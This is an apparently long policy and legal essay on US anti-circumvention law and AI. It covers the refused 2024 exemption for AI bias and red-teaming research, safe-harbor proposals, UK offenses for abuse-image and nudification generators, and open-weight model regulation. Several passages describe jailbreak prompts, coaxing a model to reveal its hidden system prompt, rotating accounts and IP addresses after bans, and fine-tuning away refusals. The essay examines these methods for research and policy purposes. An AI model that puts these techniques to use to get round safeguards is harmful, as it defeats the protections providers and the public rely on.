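Gayed names six of the ten classes: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, repair and two for video games. The television proposal would let owners remove software that identifies what they are watching. None of the six concerns research on AI, for which the Librarian refused an exemption in 2024. But the Office addressed AI training while discussing the renewal of two exemptions that let researchers at nonprofit institutions decrypt films and e-books for computer analysis. In response to the Association of American Publishers, it confirmed that these researchers may decrypt works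 to build training data for AI models if they meet the exemptions' other conditions.

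## The request for an AI research exemption

The exemption for security research may not cover someone who tests whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, because unfair advice is not obviously a security flaw. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption that would have let people bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases".

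The Librarian refused the request in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported, but for reasons favorable to researchers. Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, thought their work was valuable and probably not infringing, and that section 1201 mostly did not apply to it.

### How the request grew

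Weiss proposed no wording for the regulation and did not attend the hearing, so other supporters largely took over the request. They included HackerOne, a company that arranges for outside researchers to test its customers' systems; the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group; and academics at MIT, Princeton and Stanford. They wanted the exemption to cover research on discrimination, copyright infringement, sexual imagery and other harmful output as well as bias, and to include AI systems that don't generate anything, such as facial recognition. They eventually called this "trustworthiness" research, and Weiss agreed to the wider request. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office about the value of such research.

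The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app makers; the organizations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and trade groups for the film, music, video game and news industries. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), they argued that the request was too broad, that the supporters had not identified which access controls they needed to bypass, and that it was too early to make rules for such a new technology.

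The worry that the exemption would be too broad was reasonable. In the transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (April 2024), Michael Ayers of the Blu-ray licensing organization asked about a disc player that uses AI to sharpen old films. He wanted to know whether the exemption would apply to the player, and perhaps to the disc inside it, if someone wanted to check how the tool treated people of different races. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council called this "a terrific example" of the research he wanted to protect. Such a study would probably be worthwhile, but Geiger's answer was unlikely to reassure a film studio.

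Morgan Reed, the president of ACT, agreed that testing for bias was important. But he pointed out that a tester who doesn't contact the company first looks just like a malicious hacker, and he asked whether companies would still be able to block such people. Geiger said they would. An exemption would protect researchers only from liability under section 1201, and a provider could still suspend their accounts. He was right about the law, but this also meant that an exemption would do little about account suspensions, the problem researchers complained of most.

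### Control over hosted models

Perlmutter first narrowed the request to hosted generative AI systems, because all the evidence of obstacles concerned them. The supporters' draft would not have helped much with these systems, because it covered research on other people's computer systems only with the permission of the owner or operator, and a researcher who has the provider's permission doesn't need an exemption.

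She accepted that AI systems probably contain some copyrighted programs, such as the code for the user interface. She also thought that all four fair use factors would favor the researchers if their work involved any copying that would otherwise infringe. But the supporters still had to prove that section 1201 was the obstacle to the research.

Geiger's main example was a researcher whose account is suspended because she tests a chatbot for discrimination. The researcher opens another account with a new email address and perhaps a new credit card to continue testing. Even if she had an exemption, the provider could suspend the second account just as quickly. It could also limit how many requests she sends, withhold technical information about the answers, or change the model halfway through her study.

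The supporters' evidence fits this explanation. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because repeated attempts to get past the safeguards led to account suspensions. Midjourney banned Reid Southen twice while he was testing whether it reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished his project, but lost those accounts and his subscription fees too. Perlmutter found no sign that fear of section 1201 had affected the first project or that Midjourney had invoked the statute against Southen.

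Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, gave more direct evidence of a chilling effect. He told the hearing that his lab had considered evaluating a company's AI systems, read the terms of service and emailed the company, which never replied. The researchers worried about legal liability, especially if they lost an account and opened another. Longpre also cited an open letter, signed by more than 350 people, calling for protection of independent AI research.

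Steve Englund, who represented the entertainment and news groups, replied that the letter was about terms of service and did not mention section 1201. He said an exemption would not help if fear of breaking those terms was stopping projects. Longpre answered that the letter did mention "legal reprisal" and left out particular statutes because it was written for a broad community. His explanation is fair, but the letter still can't show how much of the fear came from copyright law.

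In its September 2024 letter to the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA gave this evidence more weight. It argued that section 1201 can deter people even when a contract already forbids the research, because the penalty for breaking the contract may be much lower. A researcher who sends a chatbot 1,000 test questions might lose a $20 subscription for breaking the terms of service. If a court treated each question as a separate act of circumvention, the minimum statutory damages would be $200,000.

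NTIA was right that a second, larger risk can matter. But researchers have reason to fear circumvention damages only if their tests could plausibly count as circumvention, and Perlmutter thought the tests very probably did not.

### Accounts and rate limits

A password check is an access control, so breaking into a provider's login system could violate section 1201. But the researchers were using passwords the provider had issued to them, in ways it did not allow.

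Most trial courts that have considered the question have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention. In a 2004 case, a company entered another firm's online service with a password that firm had issued. A federal judge in New York held that the company had not bypassed the password check, because it had entered a valid password. On the same reasoning, a researcher who opens a second account after a ban may be breaking her contract, but she has not bypassed the login system, which worked as designed.

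NTIA agreed and pointed out that the opposite rule would affect far more people than AI researchers. Anyone who opened a new account after being suspended from any online service could be liable under section 1201 and possibly face criminal charges.

Perlmutter and NTIA also agreed about rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A rate limit makes users wait but doesn't require them to supply anything to gain access. The supporters said researchers could get past these limits with "backoff", in which a program pauses after an error, and for longer each time the error recurs. Perlmutter noted that this is closer to obeying the limit than evading it, and that OpenAI's own instructions explained how to do it.

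The supporters' other method was rotating IP addresses, which makes requests seem to come from different places. Perlmutter thought this probably wasn't circumvention either, but she had little evidence and relied on a single court decision. In that case, a website had blocked all traffic from certain internet and cloud providers, but people could still reach it through others.

The scraping cases of 2026 weaken this part of her reasoning. In Google's suit against SerpApi, the judge held that disguising automated searches as human ones can count as circumvention. Google's SearchGuard differs from a simple rate limit because it requires information from the visitor's browser. So a researcher who waits between requests is probably still safe, but one who disguises a program as hundreds of human visitors to get past a similar check takes a greater risk.

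### Safeguards and prompts

A harder question was whether AI safeguards count as access controls. The U.S. Copyright Office considered filters, trained refusals, and system prompts (hidden instructions that a provider adds to each conversation to guide the model's behavior).

Researchers often test these safeguards with "jailbreak" prompts, which are requests worded to get an answer the model would normally refuse. For example, a user might present a forbidden question as part of a fictional conversation.

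Perlmutter concluded that none of the three safeguards controls access to a work in the statute's sense. Users can get an answer without supplying a key or going through any special process, and an almost unlimited variety of ordinary requests will produce one. The organizations that license disc encryption had similarly argued that getting past a safeguard gives the user no more access to the underlying program than before. A user who persuades a chatbot to write something offensive, for example, is still using the same chatbot through the same account.

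She also noted that the line between permitted and forbidden requests is blurred. In one test of 200 requests, a filter blocked 97 to 99 percent of the harmful ones but also 2 to 5 percent of the helpful ones. This is weaker support for her conclusion, since the DVD cases showed that a measure doesn't have to work well to qualify as an access control. Her better argument is that a safeguard controls the model's output rather than the user's access to the work.

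Even if safeguards qualified, Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them. She saw no evidence that the system processes such a prompt differently from any other. The prompt may defeat the safeguard's purpose without disabling the safeguard. This argument is less convincing, because the statute also forbids "avoiding" a measure, and a prompt worded to get past a filter could count as avoiding it.

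The supporters also mentioned fine-tuning, but Perlmutter thought a section 1201 claim over it would face several difficulties. Trained refusals are probably not an access control, and researchers had found that people can accidentally weaken them while fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose.

NTIA disagreed with her about one kind of jailbreak. A provider's hidden instructions may be copyrighted, and providers often train their models not to reveal them. NTIA argued that a researcher who words a request so that the model reveals the instructions anyway has bypassed a measure that blocked access to a protected work. Geiger had made much the same argument at the hearing.

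NTIA has the better argument here, because there is an identifiable work and something that blocks the user's access to it. Perlmutter answered only that jailbreak prompts, as the supporters had described them, were unlikely to involve circumvention. But NTIA's example supports a much narrower exemption than the one NTIA recommended. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot discriminates can usually find out by asking it questions, without seeing its instructions.

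Perlmutter's view of safeguards also matters for the tool ban, because the statute defines an access control the same way for the act of circumvention and for the tools. If a safeguard is not an access control, a program that generates jailbreak prompts does not violate the ban on tools that defeat access controls. The Office had no reason to decide whether such a program violates the separate ban on tools that defeat copy controls. A filter that stops an image generator from drawing a studio's characters limits copying, so the studio might have a plausible claim against someone who sells software to defeat it.

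### The limits of a favorable interpretation

Supporters and NTIA had asked the Office to say so in writing if these measures fell outside section 1201. Perlmutter largely did so, and researchers can now cite a detailed government analysis that puts most of their ordinary methods outside the statute.

But an interpretation protects researchers much less than an exemption would. With an exemption, a researcher sued by a provider could rely on a binding regulation. Without one, the researcher can only argue that the court should follow Perlmutter's reasoning, and the judge is free to disagree. Perlmutter also tied many of her conclusions to the evidence before her, which she repeatedly described as thin.

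She decided against a precautionary exemption because it might imply that similar conduct outside its terms was illegal, when it probably wasn't. For instance, a company that tests a rival's chatbot for commercial reasons might not qualify as a good-faith researcher, and a court could take the exemption as a sign that the company needed one.

NTIA's version would also have dropped the condition that researchers either use a lawfully acquired device or get the system operator's permission. Perlmutter had serious reservations about this. Earlier exemptions mostly concerned people's own discs and devices, but this one would have applied mainly to other companies' servers. Running a large AI model is expensive, and heavy unauthorized testing could make it harder for providers to offer free or cheap services. Longpre had told the hearing that the researchers he knew paid for their accounts, so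 this concern may not apply to most academic work.

As a fallback, NTIA suggested treating harmful or biased output as a kind of security flaw, so that the existing security research exemption would cover some of this work. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's permission, so it would probably not have helped researchers banned by a provider.

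Neither an exemption nor Perlmutter's interpretation protects anyone from claims under contract law or the CFAA, the federal hacking law. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is probably safe from section 1201, but the provider can still close the account, keep her money and perhaps sue her for breaking its terms. Perlmutter stressed that finding such conduct outside her authority did not mean she was approving it.

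### Why researchers use downloadable models

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by testing a model on their own computers. The academics' main source was a March 2024 paper by Longpre and more than 20 co-authors, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The paper reported that independent evaluation focused on Meta's models because they had "downloadable weights", so researchers could test them without losing an account. Perlmutter used this against the petition because supporters had not identified any research on such models that section 1201 had harmed.

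This is good evidence that open-weight models are useful to independent researchers, though it comes from people who were campaigning for better access to hosted ones. It does not mean that researchers had stopped testing hosted models, since several of the studies submitted to the Office included tests of ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard, apparently done without difficulty.

Open-weight models can't fully replace hosted ones in research, because a hosted chatbot's behavior depends on its filters and hidden instructions as well as its model, and outsiders usually can't copy those. Suppose a bank uses a hosted chatbot to answer questions about loans. A researcher who finds no bias in a similar open-weight model has learned very little about whether the bank's chatbot is biased. If providers make independent testing difficult, the public may know most about the models that are easiest to study,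 even if other models have many more users.

The evidence also matters for any proposal to restrict open-weight models. Because developers don't control access to these models, misuse is hard to stop, but developers also can't cut off a researcher whose findings embarrass them.

### Safe harbors

Longpre and his co-authors had proposed a different solution, in which AI companies would voluntarily offer researchers a safe harbor. The legal part would be a promise not to sue people who test a company's systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The technical part would protect those people's accounts from suspension. They thought both parts were necessary, because a promise not to sue is of little use to researchers if the company suspends their accounts.

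Protecting accounts is harder. A company often can't tell from a user's requests whether she is studying harmful output or wants to use it. If the company chooses which researchers to approve, it can favor friendly ones. Longpre told the hearing that existing access programs were small, and that many leading researchers had applied and been rejected or never heard back. Universities or other independent organizations could vouch for researchers instead, though this would do less for people who work alone.

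Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the idea to policymakers that June in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers, but AI safety researchers did not yet have the same support.

HackerOne (2026) took the clearest step since then in January 2026, when it published standard terms for a "Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor." An organization that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action over it, and to grant limited exceptions to its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. CyberScoop reported that the terms extend to AI safety and other research on unintended behavior.

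Authorization addresses several legal risks at once. A researcher with permission has a strong defense to claims of hacking or breach of contract, and if the copyright owner has agreed to the test, she isn't circumventing a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner." In some ways authorization protects her better than the exemption would have, since the exemption would have covered only section 1201.

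But the terms protect researchers only from organizations that choose to adopt them, and HackerOne's announcement did not name any that had. They also apply only to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. If an online shop adopts them but its chatbot runs on another company's model, the shop's terms do not protect a researcher from that company if she finds a flaw in the model. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, had said at the 2024 hearing that testers hired by one company sometimes found flaws in another company's model and were unsure whether to report them. The announcement also made no specific promise to keep researchers' accounts open.

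AI companies' older programs for reporting flaws mostly concern security. OpenAI, for example, invites people to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and pays for some reports. Its program clearly covers a leak of customers' conversations but may not cover a pattern of unfair loan advice.

Government protection has a similar gap. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. That policy does not prevent a company from suing, and it covers security research rather than research on bias. In early 2024 the Defense Department paid outsiders to look for bias in language models, but a program like that authorizes only the tests it covers.

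Perlmutter suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited supporters to petition again if they could show that section 1201 itself was stopping research. A provider's threat to sue under the statute would be strong evidence. But providers have little reason to threaten a lawsuit if they can close researchers' accounts instead.

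## AI tools made for sexual imagery, imitation and label removal

A program that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude does not break a digital lock, so section 1201 does not apply to it. Lawmakers have therefore written or proposed bans on AI tools that make sexual images, imitate people or remove the labels that identify AI content. Like section 1201, most of these laws restrict tools based on their purpose. They differ in how dominant that purpose must be and in whether safeguards can protect the supplier.

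The United Kingdom has gone furthest. Its Crime and Policing Bill, which became law on April 29, 2026, creates one offense for tools that generate child sexual abuse images and another for "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people.

### Child sexual abuse image generators

Making, possessing or sharing a sexual image of a child was already a crime in Britain, even if AI produced the image. But a model built to produce such images was not illegal in itself. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), describes offenders who take an ordinary image model, fine-tune it on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such material, found a webpage with links to models of 128 named victims.

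Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" these images, or for facilitating their creation. Possessing or supplying such a thing is also an offense, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the ban covers a file of model weights as well as a website. The government had not brought the offense into force by August 2026.

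The British offense can apply even if the forbidden use is not the tool's primary purpose, unlike the first ground of section 1201's tool ban. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on 10,000 landscape photographs and 200 abuse images so that it can produce both. He could argue under a primary-purpose test that he had mainly built a landscape model, but that argument fails under the British wording because he still adapted the model for creating abuse images.

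The offense probably does not cover general image models. According to the factsheet, it "will not criminalise AI developers". The words "for use" also support this reading, because a company that trains a model to draw almost anything has not made it for producing abuse images, even if the company expects some misuse.

A person who possesses or supplies an image generator has a defense if they can prove they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. The operator of a website that stores users' files does not commit the offense if they did not know a file was an image generator and remove it promptly after finding out. The operator therefore does not have to inspect every upload, but cannot ignore a credible report.

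Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who had proposed a broader offense, complained that the government had narrowed it to files "deliberately and exclusively created" for child abuse. She overstated the limit, since the Act does not use the word "exclusively", but she was right that the offense does little about general models that users can trick into producing abuse images. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Clement-Jones likewise complains that the bill "remains silent on general-purpose models".

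Kidron proposed requiring online services to assess and reduce the risk of being used to create abuse images. The maximum penalty would have been £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater (Parallel Parliament, *Report (2nd Day)*, 2026). In the debate on March 2, 2026, the Conservative spokesman asked what standard regulators would use to judge companies' self-assessments (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, said the proposal would duplicate the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on internet platforms, which the government planned to extend to more chatbots. Kidron replied that officials could not tell her whether the extension would cover other generative models. The Lords rejected her proposal by 145 votes to 121.

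### Nudification tools

The government widened its plans for the nudification offense. In January 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026), a minister told the Lords that the offense would not cover general tools "not designed solely or principally" to make non-consensual images. Around the same time, people were using the Grok chatbot to make and share realistic fake sexual images of real people, known as sexual deepfakes. By March another minister, Baroness Levitt, was saying the offense would cover a tool made or supplied for generating intimate images, "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose".

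The final text is in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026. A person commits an offense by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The court decides whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant was doing this. The maximum sentence is three years.

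A seller can't escape this test by claiming a private, innocent purpose. If an app's description says it is for figure drawing, but its sample pictures show women before and after the software removes their clothes, a reasonable person would probably conclude that the seller supplies it for making nude images. The same evidence would matter under the marketing ground of section 1201.

In their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers explained that the offense covers these tools whether or not the people in the pictures consent. But the Act gives suppliers a defense if they can prove they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual images. The supplier of an app that lets adults make nude pictures of themselves might qualify if the app checks a live video of the user against the uploaded photograph.

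Under section 1201, RealNetworks gained nothing by adding protection against sharing to its DVD copier. The British defense is a major improvement because it gives developers a legal reason to choose the safer design. But it leaves them with much the same uncertainty as Posner's cost test in the Aimster case, and developers who guess wrong can go to prison.

The provider of a general hosted model has a good argument that it doesn't supply the model for making nude images, and it can use filters to support its defense. Its position would be weaker if it advertised an adult mode that accepted photographs of real people. The developer of an open-weight model can remove nude images from the training data before release, but it can't filter what people do with their own copies. The Act does not specify whether a developer who publishes such a model has taken all reasonable steps.

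The Act clearly covers a variant fine-tuned to undress people in photographs. The case is harder when someone combines two models, one that draws a particular actress and another that draws nude bodies, because neither uploader has necessarily built a complete nudification tool. But the Act also covers things that facilitate the creation of intimate images, so a prosecutor could argue that either model qualifies, especially if the uploader recommends using them together.

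Hosting sites have the same protection as under the child abuse offense. The protection covers storing files that users upload, so a site that also runs the models and sends users the finished pictures may itself be supplying a generator.

### Too narrow or too broad?

End Violence Against Women Coalition's *New government measures on violent porn* (2026) calls the nudification offense "extremely limited and essentially unworkable". One concern in the Lords was that many nudification tools come from abroad. Levitt admitted that British prosecutors usually need a connection to the United Kingdom, though the offense covers British citizens and companies acting overseas. She expected the Online Safety Act to reach further, by making search engines and social networks remove offers of these tools.

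Baroness Bertin, who had led a government review of pornography, also wanted to punish people who possess the software. Levitt objected that this would treat similar tools differently, because someone who downloads a program possesses it but someone who uses it through a website does not. She added that creating or sharing a non-consensual intimate image was already an offense. The Lords voted for Bertin's proposal, subject to agreement by the House of Commons. The nudification offense in section 99 covers making and supplying a tool but not possessing one.

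Levitt's point about consistency is reasonable, but a downloaded model, unlike a website that the authorities can shut down, keeps working even after its supplier is imprisoned. However, a possession offense could also affect people who downloaded a model for lawful purposes without knowing everything it could do.

Kidron thought ministers put too much emphasis on what suppliers intended. She said a company that accidentally poisons children's food does not "get a free pass". Levitt answered that criminal law rarely punishes accidents and that regulation might suit such cases better. The reasonable-person test is a compromise between these positions, because prosecutors can rely on how a tool would appear to an outsider.

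Other places have put more effort into restricting the images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish non-consensual intimate images and requires platforms to remove them after a complaint. A California law signed in October 2025, AB 621, also allows claims against companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography site to operate, so a payment or hosting company in California could be sued even if the site's owner is abroad. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes two requirements in European Union law at the time, neither of which bans a tool: the AI Act required providers to mark synthetic media, and the Digital Services Act required platforms to have takedown procedures.

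### Permission to test

The most direct way to test whether a model will produce child abuse images is to ask it for one, but a tester who succeeds has created an illegal image. Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were therefore "legally blocked" from testing their own models, or took a serious legal risk by doing so. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, presented a testing defense as a way for companies to make sure their safeguards work.

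Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let the Secretary of State create this defense by regulation for people the government has authorized. Those people could then investigate whether someone built a tool to produce prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary tool can produce it. The government can attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister promised "rigorous conditions". The power took effect on June 29, 2026, but testers do not have this defense until the government makes the regulations and gives them permission.

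The final sections of the UK testing measure only protect an authorized tester from prosecution. They do not require a developer to let anyone test its model, so a charity that wants to examine a company's unreleased model still needs the company's cooperation. By contrast, MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025), which names the Internet Watch Foundation as a possible tester, describes the measure as creating new obligations for developers.

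In the United States, by contrast, anyone who meets the conditions of the security research exemption from section 1201 can rely on it without applying to the government for individual authorisation. That suits independent researchers better, particularly those whose findings might embarrass a company or a minister. But Britain has good reason for tighter control, because testing whether an AI tool can generate child abuse images can create those images, while testing a thermostat's software normally harms nobody.

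The British defense can also be broader than an American exemption. According to the factsheet, the government could permit suitable organizations to possess child abuse image generators, whereas Section 1201 exemptions leave the ban on tools in place.

The British list, however, omits the new offense of making or supplying nudification tools, though it includes the offenses of creating intimate images and of making child abuse image generators. An authorized tester could ask an existing app for a fake nude, but might have no testing defense if she fine-tuned a general model to see how easily it becomes a nudification tool. The Secretary of State can add the offense by regulation.

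Researchers without authorization have one other option, a defense to both image-generator offenses for anyone who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Its wording is not limited to the police, so a university researcher might rely on it, but she would have to prove her purpose after being charged. The regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have their own defenses.

### Voices, likenesses and AI labels

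Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice and likeness even when the imitation is not sexual. It allows lawsuits against suppliers of software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular person's picture, voice or likeness, if the supplier knows the person has not authorized it. A model fine-tuned to imitate one singer's voice fits that description. A general voice-cloning program probably does not, because its users choose whose voice to copy.

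The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, follows section 1201 more closely. It would cover products designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of specifically identified people, products with little other commercial purpose, and products marketed for making such replicas. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that this would give rights holders a veto over new technology. The bill avoids much of this problem by requiring that the product target specifically identified people, which a general image model does not do. But the maker of a free research tool could still have trouble showing that it has a commercially significant purpose, as under section 1201.

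Both measures make some allowance for news, commentary and scholarship. These allowances mainly help people who publish an imitation for one of those purposes, and are less useful to a researcher who wants to share the model that produced it. Under the NO FAKES bill, a site that hosts users' uploads could generally avoid liability by removing unauthorized replicas after being notified of them.

Other rules protect the labels on AI content, such as visible notices or hidden watermarks. The COPIED Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2024, mainly targets people who knowingly remove or alter these labels to deceive others. It has a limited exception for security research. Chinese rules in force since September 2025 go further by also forbidding anyone to supply tools or services for malicious label removal.

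A ban on label-removal tools is difficult to apply to general software. An ordinary photo editor can crop out a visible notice, and a screenshot can omit the metadata stored in the original file. China's malice requirement should protect the makers of ordinary editors. It gives less certainty to a researcher who publishes code to show that a watermark is weak, which is close to what Felten's team did with music watermarks in 2001.

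### How many purpose-built models are there?

The best early count comes from Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, who studied Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. By December 2024, users had uploaded 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" and downloaded them about 14.9 million times. In a closer study of about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and a similar site, Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

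Most of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an existing model without changing its original weights. Some creators needed only 20 pictures of a person, and according to one online tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a computer with a powerful graphics card.

These figures do not show how many people made sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 percent "nude", and Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures to test the models. The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and creators had reason to be discreet. The distinction between imitation and sexual use matters legally, because the ELVIS Act could cover a model that depicts one singer based on whom it imitates, while a British prosecutor would have to connect the model to intimate images.

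A later study by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, covers eight sites up to May 2026 and identifies 23,947 models advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. They include 1,105 that put minors in sexual contexts and 935 that imitate real people. The total also includes many models for adult pornography or copyrighted characters, so it is not a count of illegal tools. The study can't show whether celebrity models became less common after 2024, because Wang and colleagues searched for keywords in models' descriptions while the Oxford team counted a tag. Wang and colleagues also counted different versions and copies of a model separately.

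### What removal achieves

Sites can block some uploads when they make the effort. Civitai reported stopping 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse images and removing another five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either site designed to produce photorealistic images of children. Civitai was much less strict about models of adults. Its rules dealt mainly with the sample pictures on a model's page, so creators could upload a model suited to sexual deepfakes as long as the samples were not explicit.

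Removing a model from one site often leaves copies on others. About 41 percent of the models in the 2026 study also appeared on another site, and about 12 percent were still accessible after their original site banned them. Many of the banned models were available through CivArchive, which collects information about models and links to copies elsewhere. Civitai tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, and Wang and colleagues saw a mass migration of models to CivArchive the next day.

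CivArchive publishes no content policy. In Britain, it might also have difficulty using the protection for hosts, because that protection covers files that users provide, and CivArchive itself chooses to collect links to banned models.

Removals may still reduce casual use, since some people will not search for a second copy, but neither study measured this. The nudification offense is too new to judge by its prosecutions, but it will probably work best against businesses, as the DVD cases did. Wang and colleagues found one operation that had promoted 668 models across three sites and completed 914 paid commissions. Investigators can trace such a seller's customers, payments and advertisements.

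Many other creators seem to have little money at stake. Civitai users had tipped the creators of all the celebrity models a total of about $1,500. Half of those creators had uploaded only one model, but one user had uploaded 975. Banning the most active uploaders could therefore remove many models quickly, but it would not stop a person with 20 photographs from training a new model at home.

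## Open-weight models and fine-tuning tools

Britain's new offenses apply to models made or adapted to produce abusive images. Most open-weight models are more general. The same model can summarize a contract, translate a letter or help write malicious software, and other people can modify it after its release. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether to regulate the release, the modification or only the misuse, and who should be responsible for a harmful version that the original developer did not make.

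### California's SB 1047

California came close to putting much of that responsibility on the original developer. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

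The original developer's duty of care would have extended to any version of a covered model fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, which the bill would have treated as a derivative of the original. Someone who did more fine-tuning than that, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with duties of their own. A hobbyist who spent $500 to weaken a model's refusals would have been far below that threshold, so the duty of care would have stayed with the company that published the model.

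De Gregorio objects to this approach in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). He argues that broad duties of reasonable care favor companies that keep their models closed, because open-weight developers can't see or control what happens after release and so bear a disproportionate burden.

The bill was less harsh than this suggests. It required only reasonable care, and it did not count harm from information that ordinary people could readily find elsewhere. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. Requiring care at release is also fair, since that is the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. But nobody knew what reasonable care would mean for a model whose safeguards users can remove, and a court might have decided that it ruled out publishing the model.

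Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He was right that the bill would not have covered a small model fine-tuned for hacking. But a rule covering every small model would have reached thousands of students and start-ups.

California then settled for a disclosure law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the largest models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the bill's general duty of reasonable care.

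### NTIA's advice to wait

President Biden asked NTIA, the agency that also advises on section 1201 exemptions, whether to restrict powerful downloadable models. After receiving 332 public comments, the agency published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), which concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out later.

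NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, meaning the additional harm people could do with open weights compared with hosted models, search engines and other existing tools. Restricting a model achieves very little if the instructions it gives can be found in any library. The marginal risk is high when a model lets an amateur do something that previously took a team of experts, even if most users are harmless.

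The agency recommended that the government collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and restrict access if a model crossed them. It also wanted the government to track how long open models take to match the best closed ones. That delay can serve as a warning period. If open models are a year behind, officials who see a dangerous ability in a closed model have about a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

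This was sensible advice given the evidence in 2024, and it avoided taking useful models away from people over speculative harms. Its weakness, as NTIA acknowledged, is that proof of a serious risk might appear only after someone had released a model that posed it. The government can still act at that point if the model is hosted, but if the weights are open, it can only limit further distribution and strengthen defenses.

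### American export controls

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule covering advanced chips and the weights of some powerful models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded any model whose developer had published its weights. A company would have needed a license to send controlled weights to many foreign customers, but could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download without one.

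The exclusion followed a long-standing principle of export law, which generally does not restrict published information. It also meant the rule did not apply to open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

Export controls were again applied to hosted models in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Conner reports in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that Anthropic restored them on July 1. The government could not have cut off access to an open-weight model this way.

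The administration also reviews some new models before release, under a framework that is supposed to be voluntary. It has not published the framework, and Conner writes that it is unclear which models are covered. Hess reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) that the review exempts open-weight models made by American companies.

If that report is correct, the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a review before release is most valuable for a model that nobody can withdraw afterward. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also argues that open models should be subject to duties to reduce risk, though it calls banning them "a terrible idea". The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, since the government wants American companies to offer an alternative to Chinese models.

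### Washington's response to Chinese models

Many of the best open-weight models come from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a House select committee on China reported in November that American businesses were increasingly adopting them because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American systems. The committees also accused major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to distill American models, which means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

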